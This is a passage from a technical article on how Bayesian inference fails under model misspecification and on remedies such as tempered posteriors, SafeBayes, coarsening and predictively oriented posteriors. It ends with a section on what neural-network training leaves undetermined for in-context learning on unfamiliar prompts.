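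The lucky classifier is still wrong on 30% of new examples, so it soon makes mistakes. By then, another classifier further down the list has a perfect record on the longer dataset. As more data arrive, one bad classifier replaces another at the top, and the good one never returns there.

The argument works whenever the bad classifiers' error rate is below *H*(μ)/2, where μ is the good classifier's error rate. The gap between the learner's error rate and μ can be largest when μ is 20%, where the learner's error rate can reach about 36%. The full posterior predicts by a weighted vote of many classifiers, so Grünwald and Langford extend the argument to it by making the bad classifiers slightly worse than chance on hard examples.

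None of this violates the previous section's guarantee on total log loss, which Grünwald and Langford use to bound the number of mistakes. Whenever the Bayesian forecaster predicts the wrong label, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit of log loss. It therefore cannot make more mistakes than its total log loss in bits, which is at most slightly more than the good classifier's *mH*(μ). For μ = 20%, this limits the long-run error rate to 72%, a weak guarantee for a problem with two labels.

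The data contain enough information to find the good classifier. Grünwald and Langford prove that, for any prior that gives every classifier some weight, a simple rule finds classifiers as accurate as the best one. The rule adds a penalty of √[(ln(1/prior weight) + ln *m*)/2*m*] to each classifier's observed error rate and picks the classifier with the lowest total. In the example, the lucky classifier has no observed errors, but its penalty brings its total to about 0.46, while the good classifier's total approaches 0.20.

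The construction is somewhat artificial. If the prior weights fall as one over the position to the power *d*, the proof only works for bad error rates below *H*(μ)/(2*d*), so the gap it can establish is much smaller when the prior is steeper. Grünwald and Langford also concede that statisticians have mostly used this conversion into probabilities for classifiers with real-valued outputs. For decision trees, statisticians usually allow a different error rate in each leaf, which avoids the false assumption. The proof therefore shows that permanent failure is possible, but provides little evidence about how common it is.

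### Easy points that spoil a regression

Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same failure in linear regression. In their simplest example, each data point depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, *X* is uniform between −1 and 1, and *Y* is normal noise around 0 with a fixed variance. On tails, the point is exactly (0,0). The true curve is the flat line *Y* = 0, and about half the points lie exactly on it.

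The model class consists of polynomials of degree 0 to 50 with normal noise, and it is wrong only in assuming that the noise variance is the same everywhere. The best-fitting hypothesis is the flat line, with a noise variance halfway between those of the two types of point. It belongs to the simplest model, degree 0, which has about 56% of the weight in the prior that Grünwald and van Ommen describe. Yet the posterior moved to polynomials of higher and higher degree as data arrived, and after 100 points the posterior's average curve was far from flat. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at (0,0), ordinary Bayes performed very well, even though those points lie exactly on the best-fitting line.

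Their main experiments replaced the polynomials with up to 50 or 100 independent, normally distributed covariates (input variables). As before, half the points had all covariates and *Y* equal to zero. For the rest, *Y* was 0.1 times the sum of the first four covariates, plus noise. The models used the first *p* covariates for each possible *p*, so the best one had *p* = 4. In a control experiment, no points were set to zero, and the noise variance was halved to keep the average noise the same in both experiments. Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the results over 30 runs.

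In the control, ordinary Bayes found the right number of covariates, had a low squared error and correctly estimated how large its errors would be. Allowing 100 covariates instead of 50 made essentially no difference. With the easy points, it chose models that were much too large, and until about 100 points its squared error was roughly three times the lowest achievable. It was also overconfident, because it underestimated its squared error. It eventually recovered, but this took many more points with 100 covariates than with 50.

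That pattern suggests that Bayes would never recover with infinitely many covariates. In the published version, Grünwald and van Ommen say they have not proved this, since every experiment used finitely many covariates and a finite sample. When the number of covariates is finite, existing theorems imply that the posterior must eventually recover. However, the error at 100 data points is just as large whether or not more data would eventually remove it.

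The problem persisted in variations of the experiment, but it was smaller when only a quarter of the points were easy, or when the easy points varied a little around zero. When the true coefficients were ten times as large, Bayesian inference found the right model soon after 50 points. A uniform prior over the number of covariates gave indistinguishable results. One less informative prior on the coefficients seemed to solve the problem, but when 75% of the points were easy, the failure returned with errors 20 times larger than before. The failure therefore occurs with more than one prior, although its size depends heavily on the prior and the data.

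### How bad hypotheses combine into a good forecast

These results seem to contradict the guarantee on log loss. For a single regression hypothesis with noise variance σ²,

expected log loss = (expected squared error)/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²)

The hypothesis with the lowest expected log loss therefore also has the lowest expected squared error. Bayes' total log loss is guaranteed to be close to that of the best hypothesis, but this guarantee does not extend to squared error, because the equation holds only for single hypotheses and the Bayesian forecast is a mixture of many.

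The mixture does better on log loss than any single hypothesis because it can imitate noise that varies from place to place, while each hypothesis assumes the same noise everywhere. Complex polynomials can bend towards the noisy points while still passing close to (0,0), where half the data lie. Their predictions nearly agree at *X* = 0 and spread out elsewhere, so the mixture is very certain at *X* = 0 and less certain elsewhere.

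A simplified calculation shows how this can improve log loss while making squared error worse. Suppose the true noise variance is 0 at the easy points and 2 at the others, so the best single hypothesis predicts 0 everywhere with variance 1. A mixture instead has variance 1/4 at the easy points and variance 1 elsewhere, but away from the easy points its mean is also wrong by 1. If its forecasts are approximately normal, then:

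| | Best single hypothesis | Mixture |
|---|---:|---:|
| Squared error at easy points | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error at other points | 2 | 3 |
| Average squared error | 1 | 1.5 |
| Change in log loss at easy points (nats) | 0 | −0.69 |
| Change in log loss at other points (nats) | 0 | +0.50 |
| Average change in log loss (nats) | 0 | −0.10 |

The mixture's certainty at the easy points improves its log loss more than its wrong mean worsens it elsewhere. Its squared error is 50% higher, because certainty at the easy points does not reduce squared error.

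Grünwald and van Ommen call it hypercompression when the Bayesian forecast has a lower total log loss than the best single hypothesis. In information theory, a lower log loss means the data can be stored in fewer bits, hence the name. If the model and prior were right, the forecast's chance of beating a hypothesis drawn from the prior by *K* nats would be at most e^(−*K*). In one run of the main experiment, the forecast's lead after about 90 data points corresponded to a probability below e^(−30), less than one in ten trillion. The hypotheses with most of the posterior weight were individually predicting terribly. At around 100 points, the posterior abruptly moved to much better ones.

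Hypercompression is possible only if some mixture of hypotheses is closer to the truth, in KL divergence, than the best single one. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification bad when such a mixture exists and benign when none does. For the bag of 30% and 60% coins, the misspecification is bad if the coin being tossed is fair and benign if it is an 80% coin. Bad misspecification makes failure possible but does not guarantee it. With two coins in the bag, the posterior still settles on the better one.

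Adding all the mixtures to the class would make the misspecification benign, but it might worsen performance on the task. Grünwald and Langford point out that in classification, the mixture with the smallest KL divergence can make more errors than the best single classifier.

Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that ordinary Bayes is the right choice for anyone interested only in log loss. This matters for learned updating because researchers usually train sequence models on log loss. A network with low log loss on unfamiliar data may still have a large squared error and an implied posterior far from the best hypothesis. Testing for these problems requires measuring them separately from log loss.

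### Lowering the learning rate

The remedy that Grünwald and van Ommen studied is to give the data less weight. The generalised posterior, also called the tempered posterior, raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

generalised posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × likelihood(θ)^η

The rate η multiplies the amount by which each observation changes the log odds. A rate of 1 gives ordinary Bayes, and a rate of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of the 60% coin are about 10 to 1 with a rate of 0.34, compared with 790 to 1 under ordinary Bayes.

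At a low enough rate η, the expected odds against the best-fitting hypothesis do not grow, just as they would not if that hypothesis were true. When the coin is fair, the 60% coin is the better fit, and each toss multiplies the odds of the 30% coin against it by an average of (0.5^η + 1.75^η)/2. This factor is 1.125 at a rate of 1, but it falls to 1 at a rate of about 0.34 and stays below 1 for lower positive rates.

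Grünwald and van Ommen give a general version of this argument. They replace each hypothesis *p*_θ with a new one, *p*\*(*x*) × [*p*_θ(*x*)/*p*_best(*x*)]^η, where *p*\* is the true distribution. If η is low enough, the probabilities under each new hypothesis add up to at most one, and any missing probability can go to an imaginary outcome that never occurs. For the best-fitting hypothesis the ratio is 1, so its replacement is *p*\* and the new class is correctly specified. Ordinary updating in the new class gives the generalised posterior in the old one, because *p*\* and *p*_best are the same for every θ and cancel. The consistency theorems for correct models therefore apply, though learning is slower by a factor of about 1/η.

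Tempering also usually breaks exact coherence. With the two-coin bag and a rate of one half, the forecast before the first toss is 45%, but the average of the forecasts that would follow an imagined head or tail is 45.01%. Under exact Bayes, that average would be 45%. Even if tempering helps the posterior find the best-fitting hypothesis, it may not improve forecasts in general.

### Choosing the rate from the data

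The highest safe rate depends on the unknown truth, so it has to be estimated. The obvious method is to try several rates and keep the one whose forecasts have the lowest total log loss. In the regression experiments, this method chose rates close to 1, because hypercompression made the log loss low at the same rates that produced a bad posterior.

Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm scores each candidate learning rate by going through the data in order. At each point, it computes the generalised posterior from the earlier points and averages the hypotheses' log losses on the new point, weighted by that posterior. It adds up these averages and picks the rate with the lowest total. The ordinary score for a point is −log E[*p*_θ(*y*)], whereas the SafeBayes score is E[−log *p*_θ(*y*)], where both averages are over the posterior.

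The second score is never lower than the first, and the two are close only when the hypotheses with most of the weight make similar predictions. A mixture of the 30% and 60% coins can forecast a fair coin perfectly, but SafeBayes would still penalise each coin's separate errors. A learning rate therefore scores well only if the posterior puts most of its weight on hypotheses that predict well on their own. Another version of SafeBayes, which scores the single hypothesis whose parameters are the posterior averages, performed about as well overall.

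In the polynomial example with 100 points, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4 and recovered a nearly flat curve. In the main experiments with easy points, its squared error fell from the start and it quickly found the right number of covariates. It needed about twice as many points as in the control to reach a given error, as one would expect when half the points carry little information. In the control, it was only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

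Grünwald and van Ommen also tried standard alternatives on the data with easy points. Some choose the number of covariates. AIC and BIC do this by adding a penalty for each parameter to a measure of fit, and cross-validation by predicting points left out of the fitting. Others choose the learning rate.

| Method | What it chooses | Result with easy points |
|---|---|---|
| AIC; generalised cross-validation | Number of covariates | Errors similar to ordinary Bayes, with a poorer recovery |
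| BIC; 10-fold cross-validation | Number of covariates | Found the right model eventually, after a period of large errors |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | Number of covariates | Often still chose too many covariates at the end |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation on squared error | Learning rate | Squared error close to SafeBayes, with slightly worse estimates of its own accuracy |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation on log loss | Learning rate | Failed badly |

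None of the methods that choose the number of covariates could compete with SafeBayes with fewer than 150 data points. Whether cross-validation set the learning rate well depended on the loss it used, which supports the hypercompression explanation. It also means that someone who cares only about squared error may not need SafeBayes. Another advantage of leave-one-out cross-validation is that, unlike SafeBayes, it chooses a rate that does not depend on the order of the data.

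### Real data and later comparisons

Grünwald and van Ommen chose their example to make Bayes fail, and in 2014 they acknowledged that a statistician would probably notice that half the points are at (0,0). They did not know whether real datasets contain similar problems that are harder to notice. The only test on real data they knew of was a 2013 master's thesis by Jansen, in which ordinary Bayes did somewhat better on most datasets than a hybrid method related to SafeBayes. This was weak evidence against SafeBayes, because the hybrid also did poorly on their artificial data. Their 2017 version cites newer work by De Heide, who found several real datasets on which SafeBayes substantially outperformed ordinary Bayes. The failure can therefore matter in practice, but a few favourable datasets don't show how often it does.

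Grünwald and van Ommen write in *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”* that misspecification causes some problems that no version of SafeBayes can fix. Wu and Martin (2020) found examples of such problems in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, where they compared SafeBayes with three other ways of choosing the learning rate. They mainly checked whether 95% credible intervals contained the right value 95% of the time.

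The first test was a normal model with the wrong variance. If the assumed variance is 1 and the true variance is 4, a learning rate of 1/4 gives the posterior exactly the right width. SafeBayes came close to the ideal rate when the variance was only slightly wrong. As the error grew, its rates were too high and its intervals became much too narrow. In a linear regression where the noise depended strongly on one covariate, only one of the four methods, Syring and Martin's generalised posterior calibration algorithm, reached 95% coverage. It resamples the data many times and adjusts the rate until the intervals contain the original estimate 95% of the time. It has the advantage of being designed for coverage, whereas SafeBayes is designed to make the posterior concentrate on good hypotheses.

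The choice of method hardly affected squared error in Wu and Martin's regressions, unlike in Grünwald and van Ommen's. This is probably because Wu and Martin's model had only four coefficients, so there were no larger models for the posterior to move to. The learning rate then changed the width of the posterior but barely moved its centre.

No learning rate helped much in Wu and Martin's last example. They used logistic regression, which assumes a particular S-shaped curve, to estimate a threshold, the amount a patient's measurements must improve before the patient feels better. When the true curve had a very different shape, all four methods of choosing the rate had poor coverage. Lowering the rate can help the posterior find the best-fitting hypothesis, but here that hypothesis gave the wrong threshold. Wu and Martin got 95% coverage only after they replaced the likelihood with a loss that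 counts how often a threshold misclassifies patients, and set the rate with Syring and Martin's algorithm. With the same loss, SafeBayes still chose rates that were too high.

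## Does giving the evidence less weight improve predictions?

A lower learning rate can improve predictions when data are scarce, but the effect usually fades as data accumulate. Suppose again that the bag holds 30% and 60% coins and that the coin being tossed is fair. With a learning rate of 0.1, each toss changes the log odds by a tenth of the usual amount. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of the 60% coin are about 2 to 1 and the forecast probability of heads is 49.8%, whereas ordinary Bayes gives odds of 790 to 1 and a forecast of 60%. But after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the lower learning rate also gives odds of 790 to 1 and a forecast of 60%.

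At the lower rate, the posterior takes ten times as long to collapse onto one hypothesis, but it still collapses. Keeping two thirds of the weight on the 60% coin would give perfect predictions however long the tossing continued, but no constant rate keeps the weight there.

### Why the learning rate stops mattering

In *Predictive performance of power posteriors* ("power posterior" is another name for the tempered posterior), McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved that this pattern is general. Their theorem covers any fixed range of learning rates that stays away from zero and infinity, whether or not the model is true. It assumes that hypotheses with similar parameters make similar predictions, that the posterior concentrates around the best-fitting parameter value at every rate in the range, and that the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches that value too.

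The proof starts from the fact that the posterior weight outside a small neighbourhood of the best-fitting value falls exponentially as data accumulate. Hypotheses inside the neighbourhood make almost the same predictions, so how the posterior divides its weight among them hardly matters. For every rate, the averaged forecast therefore approaches that of the best-fitting hypothesis.

In a normal model with a known variance of 1, an unknown mean and a flat prior, the forecast for the next observation has variance 1 + 1/(*n*η) after *n* observations at learning rate η. The rate affects only the second term, which shrinks as *n* grows. If the model is true, the average excess loss after 10 observations is 0.048 nats at a rate of 1 and 0.122 nats at a rate of 0.1. After 1,000 observations, the losses are 0.00050 and 0.00052 nats.

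McLatchie and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets from this model and tried rates from 0.01 to 100. All rates above a threshold gave forecasts about equally far from the truth, and the threshold fell as the datasets grew. The same happened when the data had heavier tails than the model assumed, and in a misspecified regression where about half the outcomes were close to zero whatever the inputs. In those cases the forecasts never matched the truth, and changing the rate did not bring them closer.

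The learning rate can still matter in small samples. If a coin that favours heads lands tails on each of its first few tosses, the maximum-likelihood forecast gives heads a probability of zero. Any finite learning rate does better, because the prior keeps some weight on other biases. In the simulations with coins, the rate affected forecasts for some datasets of as many as 100 tosses. Low rates also do well when the prior is centred on the truth, because they keep the forecast close to the prior's.

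Even with these exceptions, a good rate is hard to find by testing predictions. When McLatchie and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the rate in small samples, it mostly picked an extreme, either ignoring the data or using the maximum-likelihood estimate alone. In larger samples, many rates predict almost equally well, so chance determines which one is chosen.

### When the posterior does not concentrate

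The theorem applies only once the posterior has concentrated at every rate. It therefore does not contradict the regression experiments of Grünwald and van Ommen, where a lower rate greatly reduced squared error by making the posterior concentrate on good models sooner. The theorem does not apply at any sample size to Grünwald and Langford's infinite class of classifiers, because ordinary Bayes never concentrates on the good one.

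The assumption also fails when two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. If a coin is fair but the forecaster assumes it lands heads either one-third or two-thirds of the time, the typical size of the log odds grows only as √*n*, where *n* is the number of tosses. A rate of 0.1 therefore delays near-certainty a hundredfold, rather than the tenfold it would if the log odds grew in proportion to *n*. The lower rate greatly helps a forecaster who will see only a few thousand tosses, but it too eventually leads to long spells of false certainty.

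The learning rate can also shrink as data arrive. A rate of η gives *n* observations roughly the weight of *n*η observations, and the posterior still concentrates if that product grows fast enough. McLatchie and colleagues extended their result to rates that approach zero more slowly than log(*n*)/*n*. To keep the posterior from concentrating, the rate has to fall about as fast as 1/*n*, so that the total weight of the evidence stops growing.

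### What the learning rate does change

A constant rate η has a lasting effect on the width of the posterior because it divides the posterior variance by η. With *V* and *J* as defined earlier, the interval for a single parameter has the right width when η = *V*/*J*. This ratio is 1/4 for the normal model with an assumed variance of 1 and a true variance of 4.

Tempering barely changes the prediction interval for the next observation. After 1,000 observations, lowering the rate from 1 to 1/4 raises the forecast's variance from 1.001 to 1.004, but the observations have a variance of 4. The 95% prediction interval contains the next observation only about 67% of the time at either rate. Tempering can therefore correct overconfidence about a parameter while leaving the forecasts almost as overconfident as before.

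In practice the rate has to be chosen from the data, but until recently most theory treated it as fixed. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) examined how several methods for choosing the rate behave as datasets grow. They simulated a linear regression 1,000 times, sometimes leaving an important covariate out of the model. With SafeBayes, the rate settled at a roughly constant value. With leave-one-out cross-validation on log loss, the rate fell approximately as 1/*n* when the covariate was missing, probably because the missing covariate acted as extra noise and only a posterior that stayed wide could account for it. When the model had the right covariates, cross-validation chose an effectively infinite rate in about half the datasets.

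Ray and colleagues proved that when the rate η depends on the data and falls towards zero, the posterior still approaches a normal curve around the maximum-likelihood estimate, provided η falls more slowly than 1/*n*. The posterior's mean differs from that estimate by an amount of order 1/(η*n*). This difference is negligible compared with the estimate's sampling error, which is of order 1/√*n*, only if η falls more slowly than 1/√*n*. If η falls as fast as 1/*n*, the prior continues to influence the posterior however large *n* becomes, and the normal approximation can fail.

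These guarantees cover the posterior and its mean, not forecast accuracy or interval coverage. A rate that tends to zero makes parameter intervals much too wide in large datasets. The methods for selecting the rate were also unstable. On wage data for 28,155 American men, the same cross-validation method chose an effectively infinite rate for every model Ray and colleagues tried, including models that left out relevant variables.

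One rule for selecting the learning rate can give a result that does not depend on the data. Zafar and Nicholls (2024) proposed simulating new datasets from the fitted model and picking the lowest rate at which the real data are not unusually improbable compared with the simulated data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (Le, 2026) analyses this rule for linear regression with normal noise. If the noise variance is known and the prior is flat, the check gives the same result at every rate. If the variance is unknown and the prior is the standard uninformative one, the result depends only on the rate, the number of observations and the number of coefficients. The model estimates the noise from the residuals, and the check then compares the residuals with that estimate, so their size cancels out.

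The rule then typically picks the lowest rate available. In Le's simulations with 80 observations and three coefficients, that rate was 0.1, so the data carried the weight of only eight observations. The 90% prediction intervals contained 97% to 99% of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from ordinary Bayes or from a rate chosen on held-out data. Informative priors and other kinds of noise break the exact cancellation, so the result does not show that the rule would predict poorly for the complex language model that Zafar and Nicholls had in mind.

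### Limiting the total weight of the evidence

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derived a learning rate that shrinks as data accumulate. They assume that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of ideal data that follow the model exactly. Ordinary Bayes wrongly conditions on the two datasets being identical, whereas the coarsened posterior conditions only on their being close, meaning that the KL divergence between their empirical distributions is below some tolerance. Since the right tolerance is unknown, they give it an exponential prior with mean 1/α.

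The coarsened posterior is approximately a tempered posterior with a learning rate of α/(α + *n*). The evidence then has the weight of

*n*α/(α + *n*) = 1/(1/*n* + 1/α)

observations. In the second expression, 1/*n* represents sampling error, which shrinks with more data, and 1/α represents corruption, which does not. With few data, the rate is close to 1 and updating is almost ordinary. With many data, the total weight levels off at α observations, so the posterior never collapses.

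Miller and Dunson illustrate this with a test of whether a coin is fair, giving equal prior probability to a fair coin and to a coin of unknown bias. To tolerate corruption that shifts the share of heads by about 2 percentage points, they set α = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. If corruption makes a fair coin show heads in exactly 51% of 100,000 recorded tosses, ordinary Bayes gives the fair coin a probability below one in a million, whereas the coarsened posterior gives it about 96%. If the share is 56%, well beyond the tolerance, the coarsened posterior gives the fair coin about 0.4%.

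The same cap on the evidence's weight also helps when people want to interpret a model's parts. Miller and Dunson fitted mixtures of normal curves to data from two skewed groups. Ordinary Bayes kept adding curves as the data grew, because no two normal curves fit the skewed shapes exactly. The coarsened posterior, which applies the cap, settled on two groups.

The cap does not necessarily produce good forecasts, though. If the candidates are the 30% and 60% coins and the true coin is fair, setting α to 10.4 makes the posterior settle at two thirds on the 60% coin, which gives the correct forecast of 50%. Setting α to 50 gives a forecast of 59%. The method does not find the value 10.4, because α expresses how much corruption someone expects, not how accurate the averaged forecast will be. Miller and Dunson also note that if the model is more accurate than expected, the posterior stays wider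 than it needs to be.

### Tempering the forecast itself

Overconfident forecasts can also be widened directly. The twice-tempered predictive uses the tempered posterior to average the hypotheses, but first raises each hypothesis's forecast to the same power η and rescales the result to a proper distribution. Wu and Martin (2021), in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*, considered this version and then chose a simpler one that keeps the ordinary posterior and tempers only the forecasts:

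forecast(*y*) ∝ average over the posterior of *p*_θ(*y*)^η

Raising a normal curve with variance σ² to the power η gives a normal curve with variance σ²/η. In the example where the model assumes a variance of 1 and the true variance is 4, a power of 1/4 produces a forecast with the right variance. The correction still applies after the posterior has collapsed, so it works with any amount of data.

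Wu and Martin choose the power η by resampling the data many times, computing a prediction limit from each resample, and adjusting η until the limits cover the desired share of the original observations. They tested this on 1,000 datasets of 400 observations from a log-normal distribution, using a gamma model whose tail is too thin. The 99% upper limit covered 94% of new observations before the adjustment and 99% after it. The ideal η was about 0.67 for a 90% limit and 0.32 for a 99% limit, so no single η made the whole forecast correct, and the method calibrates a forecast only at one chosen level. The method also cannot give a forecast two peaks if the best-fitting hypothesis has only one.

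### Optimising the average instead of its members

Ordinary Bayes moves away from a good mixture because its posterior minimises the average of the hypotheses' separate losses. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, replace that term with the loss of the averaged forecast. In the simplest version, the predictively oriented posterior is the distribution ν over hypotheses that minimises

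(total log loss of the forecast averaged over ν) + KL(ν ‖ prior)

As in ordinary Bayes, the prior's influence fades with more data, but the posterior approaches the mixture that predicts best. The general version can use other measures of forecasting accuracy. It multiplies the average loss per observation by an adjustable factor, which grows roughly as √*n* in the theorems.

The table compares the methods on the bag of 30% and 60% coins when exactly half the tosses are heads, using the simplest version of the new posterior.

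| Forecast of heads after | 10 tosses | 100 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 10,000 tosses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary Bayes | 49.8% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Constant rate of 0.1 | 45.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Coarsened, α = 10.4 | 47.5% | 49.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Coarsened, α = 50 | 49.1% | 57.1% | 58.8% | 59.0% |
| Predictively oriented | 47.4% | 49.5% | 49.9% | 50.0% |

Only the last method finds the right mixture without someone having to choose a suitable constant. With this method, though, a weight of two thirds on the 60% coin is that coin's share in the best forecast, not the probability that it is the coin being tossed.

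McLatchie and colleagues proved that, with enough independent data, the new posterior predicts strictly better than ordinary Bayes whenever some mixture of hypotheses beats every single one. Its forecasts approach those of the best mixture at a rate of about log(*n*)/√*n*. If a mixture matches the truth exactly, the new posterior's prediction intervals also reach the right coverage. If the model is true, the new posterior concentrates on the true hypothesis and loses little compared with ordinary Bayes.

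The predictively oriented posterior can also concentrate when the model is false. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, the 60% coin predicts better than any mixture, so the posterior concentrates on it, just as it does in ordinary Bayes. Concentration is therefore not evidence that the model is right, even though a spread-out posterior on a large dataset is a sign of misfit.

One experiment divided a square into four quadrants. Points in one quadrant always had the label 0, points in the opposite quadrant always had the label 1, and labels in the other two were random. With 1,000 points, Bayesian logistic regression concentrated on a single straight boundary and was overconfident in the random quadrants. The new posterior averaged over boundaries that assign the same labels in the first two quadrants but different labels in the random ones, and its predictions were close to the true probabilities.

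The method also improved predictions on real data. McLatchie and colleagues used the colours and brightness of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars to predict their redshift, which measures how far the expansion of the universe has stretched their light. Ordinary Bayes gave overconfident intervals at levels above 90%, because the data had a longer tail than the model allowed. The new posterior had much better coverage and a lower log loss on held-out objects.

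Their interpretation of a golf dataset is less certain. For 5,988 putts by professionals, the new posterior had two peaks for the effect of distance on success, which they suggest could reflect two groups of golfers. The peaks do show that one logistic curve fits the data badly. But the log loss depends only on the predicted success rate at each distance, and two groups can produce the same rates as one group whose success follows a different curve, so the peaks don't establish that there are two groups.

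The main drawback is computation. Even simple models have no formula for the new posterior, so McLatchie and colleagues approximate it by simulating many sets of parameters that move in response to one another. The simulation needs careful tuning, and straightforward implementations are infeasible for models with very many parameters. The posterior also has no simple update rule, so the forecaster has to return to the whole dataset when a new observation arrives, whereas ordinary Bayes needs only the current posterior and that observation.

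### Why sharpening can help neural networks

Giving the evidence more weight often improves the predictions of Bayesian neural networks. These networks apply Bayes' rule to their parameters and average the predictions of many possible parameter settings, whereas in-context learning leaves the parameters fixed. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues drew attention to the cold posterior effect, in which raising the whole posterior, including the prior, to a power above one makes it narrower and often improves predictions.

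Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, tested how much to sharpen the posterior. They trained ten networks on each of four image datasets and approximated the posterior by a normal curve around each network's trained weights. The narrowest posterior nearly always gave the most accurate labels, so averaging over weight settings was no better than using the trained network alone. For log loss, the best posterior could be sharper than the ordinary one, flatter, or the same, depending on the dataset. Flatter posteriors could improve calibration, but usually reduced accuracy.

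Some explanations attribute the effect to the model of the labels. Benchmark datasets often keep only images on which several people agreed, so their labels are less noisy than the likelihood assumes and each should get more weight. In the normal example, by contrast, the data were noisier than the model assumed and should have received less. Other explanations attribute the effect to data augmentation (training on cropped or rotated copies of the same images), which makes it unclear how many observations the dataset contains. But as Pitas and Arbel point out, the effect also appears without curation or augmentation. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites an argument that the effect depends on the network's architecture, and adds that it also casts doubt on the priors on the network's weights.

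The approximation to the posterior may also be at fault. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) studies a common approximation that treats all parameters as independent. In the normal models it analyses, this approximation can make forecasts too wide, and a suitable amount of sharpening restores the exact Bayesian forecast. Sharpening may therefore help because it corrects the approximation's error, even if Bayes' rule gives the data enough weight.

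The effect also appears outside image labeling. *Priors Matter* (2025) compared five settings, with 50 runs each, in deep Q-learning, where a network learns by trial and error how valuable each action is, and reports that sharper posteriors did better. No single explanation accounts for all the results. Pitas and Arbel found that at a fixed degree of sharpening, accuracy depended on which trained network they started from, even with the same likelihood and labels, so label noise cannot be the only cause.

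## What does training leave undetermined outside the model class?

The forecasters in the previous sections followed explicit formulas, which determine their predictions even when the model is false. A trained network has no such formula and approximates Bayes' rule because doing so lowered its training loss. That loss may depend very little on the network's predictions on unfamiliar data.

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, gives an example in the note *A Research Question*. A transformer is trained on tosses of coins that land heads either one third or two thirds of the time, and is then given tosses of a fair coin. Exact Bayesian updating produces long runs of near-certainty in one wrong coin or the other, although a constant forecast of 50% would be best. The transformer might match the Bayesian forecasts, do better by forecasting 50%, or produce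 nonsense. Huszár argues that training does not determine which of these it will do, because long prompts of this kind are so improbable in the training data.

### How rare fair-coin sequences are in training

If both kinds of coin are equally common, the training distribution gives a particular sequence of *h* heads and *t* tails, with *n* tosses in all, the probability

½(1/3)^*h*(2/3)^*t* + ½(2/3)^*h*(1/3)^*t* = (2^*h* + 2^*t*)/(2 × 3^*n*)

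With equal numbers of heads and tails this becomes (√2/3)^*n*, which is 0.943^*n* times the probability under a fair coin.

Any particular long sequence is improbable, even from a familiar coin, so the probability of a single sequence is a poor guide to how much training constrains the network. The loss depends on the combined probability of all fair-looking sequences. The table counts a sequence as fair-looking if its number of heads falls in the range that covers about 96% of fair-coin runs. The last column gives the most that the average loss on the next toss could increase if the network forecast 50% after all such sequences instead of following Bayes.

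| Tosses | Range of heads | Share of training sequences in the range | Largest added loss (nats) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 40–60 | 9.7% | 0.0055 |
| 200 | 86–114 | 0.3% | 0.00016 |
| 500 | 228–272 | 1 in 120 million | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1,000 | 468–532 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ |

Huszár's argument is therefore weak for prompts of 100 tosses, because almost a tenth of the training sequences look fair at that length and the network is often trained to forecast what follows them. The argument is very strong at 1,000 tosses. Giving heads a probability of 1% after every fair-looking sequence of that length would raise the network's loss by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ nats, far too little to detect in any training run.

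Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) prove in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* that if a network's average loss exceeds that of exact Bayes by Δ nats, its forecast after a prompt with training probability *q* can differ from the Bayesian forecast by at most √(Δ/(2*q*)). The bound is therefore weaker for rarer prompts. For a group of prompts with total probability *q*, the same formula limits the root-mean-square error. An excess loss of 0.0001 nats limits this error to 2.3 percentage points on the fair-looking sequences of 100 tosses and to 14 points on those of 200, but sets no limit on those of 500.

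A similar argument applies to language models. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) start from the theory of Xie and colleagues, in which a model infers a hidden concept from the examples in its prompt. They take a model with this ability and swap the probabilities of the two most likely answers after a few long prompts, so that the altered model answers those prompts wrongly. Longer prompts are rarer, so choosing long enough ones can make the KL divergence between the two models arbitrarily small. A nearly perfect loss therefore cannot guarantee in-context learning.

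The proof constructs a separate altered model for each prompt length but does not show that training would ever produce one. Language models do learn from examples in practice. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive biases, the tendencies of an architecture and its training method to favour some solutions over others with the same loss.

### Prompts with zero probability

Even a perfect training loss does not determine how a model continues a prompt that cannot occur in training. Reizinger and colleagues demonstrated this with a transformer trained on strings of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. These strings follow two rules: the numbers of *a*s and *b*s match, and no *a* comes after a *b*. A prompt that begins *abaa* breaks the second rule, but a continuation can still satisfy the first by adding *b*s.

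On prompts of this kind, the transformer's continuations matched the numbers of *a*s and *b*s 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. Reizinger and colleagues also trained one network with an extra penalty that encouraged matching and another with a penalty that discouraged it. All three reached the same minimal test loss, but they matched the numbers at very different rates.

Random starting weights alone can also decide a network's answer, as they did in the 100 small networks that Müller and colleagues trained on the inputs 0 and 1. The networks agreed more when the inputs included noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With this noise, Bayes' rule favors label 0 for every input below 0.5 and label 1 for every input above it. But only about 3 in 100,000 training examples fall between 0.4 and 0.6, so the noise probably helped mainly by narrowing the gap that the networks had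 to fill in without data.

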